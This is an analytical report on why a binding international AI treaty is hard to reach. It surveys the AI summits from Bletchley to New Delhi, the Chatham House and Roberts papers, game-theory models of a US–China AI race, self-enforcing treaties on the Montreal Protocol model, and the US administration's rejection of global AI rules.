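# Obstacles to binding international agreement on AI: great-power rivalry, middle-power strategy and weak enforcement

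## What would a binding international agreement on AI be, and what exists now?

A binding international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would set obligations for states under international law on how they and the companies on their territory build or use AI systems. Since 2023, dozens of governments have signed non-binding joint statements at a series of world summits on AI. The Council of Europe has drawn up a binding convention on AI and human rights, but no treaty limits how capable companies may make their AI systems.

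People disagree about whether governments could go further. In March 2026 Rowan Wilkinson, Alex Krasodomski, Isabella Wilkinson and Francisco Javier Varela Sandoval published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* through Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. They argue that the present political economy of AI makes binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of the technology "close to impossible". Others think binding rules are achievable, and some think they would do more harm than good.

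### Declarations, treaties, verification and enforcement

Arguments about AI agreements often confuse four different things. One is a declaration, which is a statement of what governments intend or hope for. According to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), a short glossary of legal terms, states often choose the word to signal that they do not mean to create binding obligations. Declarations can become binding over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began in 1948 as a statement of aspirations, and its provisions have since become customary law.

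A treaty obligation is a legal duty from the start. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for other treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title. Once a treaty is in force, the Convention requires the parties to perform it in good faith, and a government cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach.

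States usually join a treaty in stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that when a treaty requires ratification, a state that signs it shows that it is willing to continue the process and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but is not yet bound by its terms. The state formally consents to those terms by ratifying. The treaty then enters into force on a date fixed by its text, often some time after a set number of states have ratified, and only for the states that have consented.

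A binding agreement does not guarantee that anyone will notice a breach or act on it. Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. Enforcement is what happens to a party that breaks it, and who has the power to make that happen. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) notes that states created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors compliance with nuclear rules, in 1957, but that it gained substantive powers only after they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

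Being binding and being enforceable are separate properties of an agreement, though Wilkinson and colleagues join them in the phrase "binding, enforceable coordination". A treaty that obliged states to report AI accidents would bind them even if no court or council could punish them for failing to report. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of them went on to work with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed, and that the others faced no repercussions because the recommendation is non-binding. A treaty might not have done much better without some way to check compliance and some consequence for ignoring it.

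### What an agreement might cover

An AI model is a computer program that a developer trains by adjusting an enormous set of internal numbers, called model weights, until the program does well at its task. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, while others keep the weights secret. Training and running models takes compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Few companies can afford to train one, and most of those are in the United States or China.

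Governments could limit that training by capping the compute a developer may use, or by forbidding work towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), as one proposed treaty would. Such limits would restrict the technology the United States and China are competing over, and each would want a way to check what the other's data centres are doing. But Roberts and colleagues observe that the capacity to develop and regulate AI is so concentrated that a deal between just China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks.

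A ban on particular uses of AI does not require anyone to inspect training runs. But once the weights of a capable model are public, each government must enforce the ban against every user in its territory, and governments do not agree on what to ban. All members of the G20, a group of large economies, support the principle that AI should be fair. According to Roberts and colleagues, applying this principle in the EU involves banning facial recognition, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognise ethnicity.

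Secrecy is a further obstacle to agreement on military uses of AI. Governments have talked at the UN since 2014 about lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. A state that gives up these weapons under a treaty while a rival secretly keeps them may be worse off than if it had never signed. Such violations are hard to detect because outsiders can't easily inspect the software inside a weapon.

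Incident reporting would be the least demanding obligation. Each state would have to tell the others when an AI system on its territory failed dangerously. The transparency obligations for nuclear accidents that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster are a loose precedent. Much of the reluctance would come from companies. Chatham House notes that AI developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do, and security reasons not to disclose vulnerabilities.

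It may be impossible to agree on a binding cap on training but possible to agree on a binding duty to report accidents, so anyone who says a binding agreement on AI is impossible should say which kind they mean. Wilkinson and colleagues partly do this when they allow that limited coordination is possible in narrow domains and place the deadlock at frontier AI. They write that most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to constrain frontier capabilities or the use of AI in defence.

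### The summits so far

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries attending agreed to a statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They resolve only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies at home, and cooperate, while "recognising our approaches may differ". Six months later, South Korea and Britain hosted a second summit in Seoul, which produced one text for leaders and another for ministers. Both are set out in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

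The Paris summit of February 2025 broadened the discussion to include jobs, energy and access to AI for poorer countries. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published its statement with the list of signatories. It was the first summit statement that the United States refused to sign, and Britain did not sign either. Neither government immediately explained why, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The British government later said that the text did not go far enough on global governance and national security, so refusing a declaration does not always mean wanting fewer rules. The statement was a light commitment even for those who joined it. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classed it as a non-binding instrument and gave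 member governments until noon the next day to answer yes or no.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In the week it opened, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that it would probably not produce a meaningful governance agreement, partly because the platform was too crowded. The full text of the summit's declaration, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), supports that prediction. Its seven themes range from access to AI resources to energy efficiency. The word "voluntary" appears at least once under each theme, and the word "risk" does not appear in the text.

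| Summit | What it produced | Who joined, who did not | Legal force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 | None | UK government |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU for the first, 27 and the EU for the second; China is on neither list | None | Australian government |
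| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China; the United States and Britain declined | None | Prime Minister of Canada |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain; Nigeria and Türkiye, both at Bletchley, are not listed | None | Embassy of India in Belgrade |

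India's state broadcaster reported 88 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), and a government portal later listed 91 (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*). Either figure is about three times the number at Bletchley. Bletchley was a much smaller meeting, so the increase does not establish that support for governing AI has tripled, or that the text attracted signatures only because it asked for so little. Still, the United States turned down one non-binding text in 2025 and a year later endorsed another, which does not mention risk.

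The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that outlast the meeting, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), but its published aims do not include a treaty. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. The UN has also started its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026.

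### The Chatham House argument

The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it chooses, so Wilkinson and colleagues argue that it has no incentive to accept limits by treaty. They also say China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. They give no source for that claim, though much of their argument depends on it. Both governments, they write, believe very advanced AI would give whoever develops it first an advantage no rival could match, so each sees coming second as a threat to its survival.

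Middle powers are states that cannot match the United States or China in AI but have some influence over how others develop, use or govern it. They worry about losing access to frontier technology and about their place in an economy that depends on it. On this account, that worry has made them less interested in strict rules, and they pursue access instead.

According to the paper, the UN generally cannot override sovereign states on technology, and it lacks the speed and technical staff to keep up. It also tends to work by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, which weakens texts to what the least willing member will accept.

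Private money is the fourth obstacle. Chatham House cites an industry estimate of $527 billion for capital spending in 2026 by the hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run data centres on the largest scale. It compares this with the €1 billion that the EU allotted to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. The ratio means less than it seems to, because the first figure covers buildings and chips and the second covers regulators. The more important claim is that governments lack the computers, engineers and legal authority to evaluate models independently, and so depend on what developers choose to tell them.

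Finally, governments disagree about basic facts. States that assess the risks differently cannot agree on what to limit, and if they did sign an agreement, they would dispute every accusation of a breach. The paper adds that allies are abandoning the values they used to share and trading economic benefits instead. It concludes that rapid progress toward an agreement may have to wait for a crisis.

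This report tests the claim in the paper's summary that binding coordination "appears difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions". "Difficult" and "impossible" require different evidence, since one serious treaty that included both the United States and China would disprove "impossible" but not "difficult". How much each of the five obstacles matters also depends on the kind of agreement. Middle powers' preferences matter a great deal if an agreement needs a hundred signatures, but perhaps very little if the United States and China could settle the matter between themselves. The "current conditions" are those of March 2026, when the paper described AI as "a peripheral concern to decision-makers" but predicted that this would change within two years.

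Two years earlier, Roberts and colleagues had published an academic paper on the same question, with a shorter list of barriers divided into two kinds. First-order problems arise because no government above states can guarantee that others will keep their word, and because states trust each other less when they see AI as a source of economic and military advantage. The paper cites a Chinese delegate who told the UN Security Council in 2023 that American export controls (rules that restrict the sale of chips and other technology abroad) were undermining prospects for cooperation on AI. Second-order problems come from the institutions that should ease this mistrust. There are too many of them, they adapt slowly and their mandates overlap, which lets companies choose the most convenient standards body. Disagreement over priorities, such as whether to focus on present harms or possible future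 catastrophes, makes both kinds of problem worse.

Both papers list rivalry and weak institutions as barriers. Roberts and colleagues don't treat private investment or the middle powers' pursuit of access as separate barriers, although they worry that big companies could capture a new international regulator. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the concentration of AI in a few places puts the decisions in the hands of two rivals and a few private companies, while Roberts and colleagues think it leaves some room for agreement, at least in theory, because so few parties would have to agree. They call the barriers significant but not insurmountable.

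They are still not optimistic about a grand treaty. They consider a central AI regulator modelled on the IAEA unworkable in practice, and would rather strengthen and connect existing bodies, as climate diplomats did after the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments draft treaty frameworks now and keep them ready to use after a disaster.

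## Why might states fail to agree even when all would gain?

Roberts and colleagues count the lack of any government above states among the most basic barriers to an AI agreement. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out how much this hinders agreement. That depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing to develop AI is, how quickly it would discover a breach, and whether a cheater could keep its gains.

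### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between restraint (holding back the most powerful AI) and racing. The table shows each country's score for each outcome, where higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to race to develop AI or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race without either making a mistake, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty that only records a promise to hold back doesn't change these numbers, so both countries could sign it and still race.

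But countries deal with each other for years, and one that cheats today may lose the other's restraint tomorrow. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one, so that at d = 0.9 a point next period is worth 0.9 now. Suppose each side holds back until it discovers cheating and then races for ever. If discovery takes k periods, a cheater collects 5 in each of them and 1 in every period afterwards, while an honest country collects 3 throughout. Averaged over time with those weights, honesty pays as long as

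3 ≥ 5(1 − d^k) + 1(d^k), which simplifies to d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A government with d = 0.9 will keep the agreement if the other side would catch it cheating within six periods, since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. A government with d = 0.7 will keep it only if it would be caught within one period. If a period is three months, the other side has 18 months to catch the first government but only three to catch the second.

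The threat of punishment deters cheating only if there are later rounds in which to punish it. If both sides know which round will be the last, neither can punish cheating in that round, so both cheat. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the start. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, argue that AI may have something like a last round. They treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, as a single event that ends the game and could happen in any round. The sooner governments expect AGI, the less they value the steady returns from cooperation relative to the prize for reaching it first.

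The calculation also assumes that a cheater's payoff drops to 1 once the other side finds out. If a secret head start lasts, the cheater instead gets some larger amount, L, in every later period, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ 2/(5 − L). With L = 2 and d = 0.9, the other side has three periods to catch a breach, not six. With L = 3, the right-hand side equals 1 and no detection is fast enough, because a cheater under punishment does as well as it would have done by keeping its word. A head start in AI could last because knowledge of how to train a better model is much harder to take away than an illegal missile, which an inspector can demand be destroyed.

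Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this problem with two AI firms, and they think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each can also hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. Restraint can't last when the danger is low, however short this delay is, but it can last with any delay when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats builds a lead that its rival never closes, even if the rival starts racing later.

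The longest delay that restraint can survive depends heavily on the danger. With the growth and discount rates from one of the paper's worked examples and a constant rate of disaster, that delay is about 0.27 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.75 per unit, and about 0.61 units at a rate of 0.9. One unit is the time a firm at full speed takes to add one unit of capability. Even when the delay is short enough, restraint is not guaranteed, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium (an outcome that neither side can improve on by changing course alone) at every delay.

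### The stag hunt

Now suppose racing endangers the country that does it, perhaps because it could lose control of what it builds, and this danger lowers the payoff for racing against a restrained rival from 5 to 2. The other payoffs stay the same. A country whose rival holds back now gets 3 by also holding back and 2 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But if the rival races, the country still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

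If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice when p is more than one half. A treaty can therefore work more easily here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because each side only needs to believe that the other will probably hold back.

What governments believe about the danger determines which game they are in, and both must believe in it for cooperation to work. Suppose government A scores racing alone at 2 but government B still scores it at 5. B will race whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race too. A may race even if it only suspects that B sees things this way. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows them and knows that the other does.

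Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would overpower any military, as people who favour racing usually assume, then rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished, and a system that escaped control would threaten its builder as much as anyone. Their example gives payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, and 2 and 0 when only one side races. Their argument requires the 2 to go to the racer, although their printed table gives it to the other side. On that reading, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back, which fits their view that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

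That conclusion depends on mutual restraint being worth far more than any other outcome, and on the rival being willing to restrain itself. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If Washington thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, it builds the system.

A government that sees little danger may be in neither game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an artificial race in which two players who always take the safe option can expect 59 points each. Two who always take the unsafe option can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Mutual caution is better only if the risk of that disaster is above about 13%. Below that, an agreement to slow down would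 make both players worse off. A government that refuses to sign may believe the real risk is too low for an agreement to benefit it.

It is hard to tell from what people say which game they think they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would call for a pause if all his rivals were certain to join it. He replied, "I think so." A player in a stag hunt would answer that way, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma could too, since he would lose nothing by saying it and might persuade the others to stop.

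### Governments do not agree about AI, and keep changing their minds

Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that governments share a view of AI or could hold one long enough to negotiate a treaty. His main evidence is how they responded to the American "diffusion framework", a plan to sort countries into three tiers by how freely they could import advanced chips. Leicht argues that if governments had understood how much computing power might matter to their security, they would have bargained hard over their tiers, with threats, counter-offers and top-level meetings. India would have fought its place in the second tier, and the EU would have fought a plan that treated its members differently. Leicht takes the lack of such bargaining as a sign that foreign ministries had no idea what was happening in AI.

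The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, a few months after its publication. Another possible explanation is that some governments expected this and so had no reason to use up favours trying to change it.

Leicht's second argument is that governments may change their views of AI several times during the months or years a negotiation takes. When a government starts to take AI seriously, it also changes its mind about which risks are real and which benefits it must not miss. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on consumer markets. Once AI became a mainstream political issue, ministers and heads of government took over from their advisers. They had little reason to trust compromises that other people had reached with different priorities, and the Act almost failed. A treaty that started with deepfakes and copyright and ended with weapons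 would have the same trouble.

The AI Act did become law, however. EU governments had institutions that could keep negotiations going when the political mood changed. Parties to a new treaty would not have such institutions.

Chatham House writes, in nearly the same words as Leicht, that states "disagree radically" on how important and strategic AI will be. It adds that they therefore bring different budgets to the problem and differ in what they would trade away. The Chatham House paper came later and discusses Leicht's work elsewhere, so its agreement is weak corroboration.

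Agreement can also become easier when people change their minds. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. If governments came to share this view, some might move from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt. But they would have to do so at roughly the same time, and Leicht's argument gives little reason to expect that. Leicht would rather governments prepare narrow agreements to use after something has gone wrong.

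### Would a bigger danger stop the race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, and many later papers start from it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus the "enmity" between teams to each of the others.

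In a model with two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity falls by half in the two-team case, both teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

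In this example, the risk for two fully hostile teams rises to 67% if teams know their own capability, or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that can see a close rival will do so to stay ahead. More generally, Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'.

Each team in this model chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. The teams also can't make a deal or punish anyone for breaking one, so the result describes a world without an agreement and is a poor guide to whether one could hold.

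More recent models differ over whether fear of catastrophe can restrain a race. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the arms race is a prisoner's dilemma because each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. That formula has no term for catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe cannot restrain either country in this model.

Abraham and colleagues model a race to AGI between two countries. If both develop AI at the same pace, they have equal chances of getting there first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls from 0.5 to some smaller number, x. The winner receives A and the other country receives B, but both lose c if either has accelerated. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it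 is more than 2, they are in a stag hunt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, likewise finds that cumulative catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for countries to pause. They compare a country that pauses with one that races and accepts a 15% chance of losing control of AI if it wins. For two equally capable countries and a winner that takes everything, their formulas imply that both will race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each would pause only if it expected the other to pause. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser still got 30% of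 the prize, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.8. When one country is well ahead, the leader may also pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm of losing control of AI is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. Two of these researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence shows concern, but not what governments would give up because of it. The New Delhi Declaration's omission of risk is evidence against their view.

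Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a government that takes the danger seriously will race. In the paper's model, the first country to deploy AGI makes an investment and wins a prize if the system turns out to be safe. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer a disaster of size D. Each country faces the same chance of the same disaster whether it leads or follows, so D does not affect its decision. With an investment of 9 and a 90% chance that the system is safe, each competitor finds deployment worthwhile once the prize reaches 10, however large D is. A planner who cared about both countries would wait until the prize was worth about 32 if D were 100, and about 232 if D were 1,000.

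The problem gets worse if each country thinks it is more careful than its rival, because a country that expects its rival to be reckless will race harder the more it fears a disaster.

Tan attributes the difference from the RAND result to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have yet to start racing, while Tan describes a race in which each country takes the other's acceleration for granted. More precisely, the two disagree about whether one country's restraint would change the other's behaviour. Holding back makes a country no safer if its rival will deploy anyway, so the size of the disaster matters only if the rival would stop too and the disaster could be avoided. Reliable information about the rival's conduct is therefore more valuable than further warnings about the danger.

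Better information about rivals can, however, make a race harder to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can stop only once and may suspect that a rival will never stop. With little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either do the same or stop at once. Somewhat faster detection can then prevent an early stop, because each firm can wait until it sees the other stop first. Much faster detection makes an early stop possible again. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early stages of a race but to cause panic near the end, when a country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first.

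The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. This gives some support to Roberts and colleagues' hope that an agreement is easier because so few countries are at the frontier.

These models cannot establish which game the United States and China are playing now, because nobody has measured how either government values the outcomes. The models do show that purely self-interested governments could in principle agree to limit frontier AI if both think the danger is large, each believes the other might stop, and neither can get far ahead in secret.

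### Treaties that enforce themselves

The games so far have two players. A treaty with many members adds a problem, because countries outside it can enjoy its benefits without taking on its obligations. The economist Scott Barrett has studied this problem in environmental treaties, notably in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Because no one can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, Barrett looks for self-enforcing treaties, in which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

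A simple version of the argument has 100 identical countries. Cutting pollution costs a country 1 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. No country will do this alone, but a group of four will, since each member pays 1 and receives 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If one left, the other three would get only 0.9 each, less than the cost, and would stop cutting too, so all four stay. A fifth country has no reason to join, because it gets 1.2 without cutting pollution and would get only 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 as a member. The treaty stops at four members, each better off by 0.2, although full cooperation would have made every country better off by 29.

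If the benefit is only 0.011, it takes 91 countries to make cutting worthwhile, so the treaty has 91 members, but each gains just 0.001. Many countries join only when there is little to gain. Negotiators face a related choice over a treaty's terms. They can attract more members by asking less of each, but a demanding treaty will often have few members.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member state eventually joined. Barrett credits measures that changed countries' incentives. Members restricted trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing markets, and factories had less reason to move abroad to escape the rules. In 1990 the members also set up a fund to pay poorer countries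 the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that an AI treaty may lack. The American government estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country did the same. Manufacturers could sell substitutes. A country that kept making CFCs gained some sales but no lasting power over the others.

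Trade measures could still help draw countries into an AI agreement. If the United States and China agreed on limits, they could withhold chips and computing services from countries that stayed outside. Other countries would find it much harder to use this threat against those two, because they would be cutting themselves off from the main suppliers. Attracting members therefore matters more for rules that need many countries, such as a ban on certain uses of AI, than for a cap on frontier training.

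Payments might do more to slow the leaders. Tan proposes a treaty that guarantees the loser of the race a share of the winner's gains, which makes coming second less frightening. In the example above, the loser's share would have to reach about 34% with a disaster of 100, or about 48% with a disaster of 1,000, before the competitors waited as long as the planner would. But the winner would have to hand over that share after gaining, on Tan's assumptions, overwhelming power over the loser. Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, paid into their fund year by year, while each still needed the others to comply.

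## Why does the United States reject binding global rules?

The Trump administration has opposed international control of AI since early 2025. Some of its reasons apply to any treaty, others only to particular kinds. Instead, it restricts what China can buy, mainly through export controls on advanced chips.

### From Paris to Shenzhen

The United States declined to sign the statement of the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. But he did want international rules that encouraged the development of AI.

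In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that too many international bodies, including the UN and the G7, had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan's chapter on diplomacy is largely about selling American AI to allies and keeping it from adversaries. Two weeks later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told Asia-Pacific ministers that America intended to remain the leader in AI and to be "the global partner of choice" (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). He titled the speech "Accelerating American AI Exports".

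In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, Trump had promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance, so the administration does not object to every binding treaty or every form of verification. Its objections do extend to some bodies without binding powers. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing a UN scientific panel to assess evidence on AI.

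The United States has accepted some non-binding international texts on AI, including the New Delhi Declaration. In 2025 the members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, approved a pact on AI, according to The Express Tribune. APEC works by consensus, so the United States could have blocked the pact. But APEC commitments are voluntary, so it risked little by approving it.

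At the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, which has been his administration's official term since September. The menu on the White House web page *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026) lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the top priorities, above the economy and national security.

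Reporters disagree about what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) gives the same words and credits the White House press pool, a small group of reporters who share their notes with other outlets. Three other reports have "globalist" instead of "robust": CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026), Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), and Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) for the Associated Press.

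There is no official transcript, so Trump could have said either word. If he said "globalist," he left Washington free to regulate AI at home, but if he said "robust," he opposed strict rules from anyone. The rest of his sentence is broad enough to fit both readings. In either case, he was rejecting a treaty that limits frontier models, although in the pool's excerpts he named no particular law or proposal he meant to block.

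### What would a treaty cost the United States?

The United States can regulate American developers at home, so Wilkinson and colleagues see no incentive for it to accept a treaty. Leicht adds that the country has no regulatory standard of its own to spread through a treaty. Most of what it wants from other countries, such as factories, military bases, intelligence and help with export controls, lies outside AI regulation.

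This argument is good for the risks from American models but poor for those from Chinese models, which Congress cannot restrain in China. The administration itself says those risks are serious. The day after Trump's speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. The argument also assumes that Washington would regulate at home if it saw the need. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gives other governments little reason to rely on American self-restraint.

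A treaty might also constrain the leading country most. Suppose American developers are a year ahead of Chinese ones, and both countries agree to build nothing more capable than today's best American model. American developers would have to stop at once, while Chinese developers could continue for a year until they caught up, and the United States would lose its lead. China would give up only what it would have built after that.

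But a treaty can set different limits for different countries. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain five tons of battleships each for every three it allowed Japan. Leicht uses the treaty to show how much depends on timing, since it came only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and America had little need of more ships. It also shows that a leading country can write part of its lead into the terms. An AI treaty could likewise give the United States a larger allowance of compute. China might refuse, and an unequal agreement may not last. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty.

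The fear that China would cheat is harder to answer, because an agreement depends on catching breaches early. Leicht points out that checking compliance would be a burden for both countries, since inspectors might need to see confidential models and records of chip imports. Even the amount of compute behind a model may be a secret worth keeping. Researchers have made progress on verification methods, he writes, but suspicious governments would also have to accept the results. On this view, Washington doubts inspectors' findings in China would be reliable and does not want inspectors in American laboratories.

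Like a treaty, US controls on chip exports depend on catching violators. Smugglers can move chips through third countries, and buyers can hide who will use them. The administration relies on these controls even though it knows people evade them, so the possibility of evasion can't be a sufficient reason to reject a treaty. The administration would have to show that cheating on a treaty would be harder to detect or would do more damage.

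Vance and Kratsios put more weight on the danger that foreigners would gain power over American companies. But a treaty gives an international body only the powers that its members agree to, and it need not create a body at all. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles through treaties that let each inspect the other, so an objection to a UN regulator doesn't apply to a treaty like these with China. Staying out of treaties also doesn't protect American companies from foreign rules. The EU's AI Act applies to those that sell in Europe whether or not the United States has signed a treaty. Leicht notes that some people once hoped the United States would support international governance to make it easier for its firms to operate abroad. Instead, it has pressured Europe directly, with some success.

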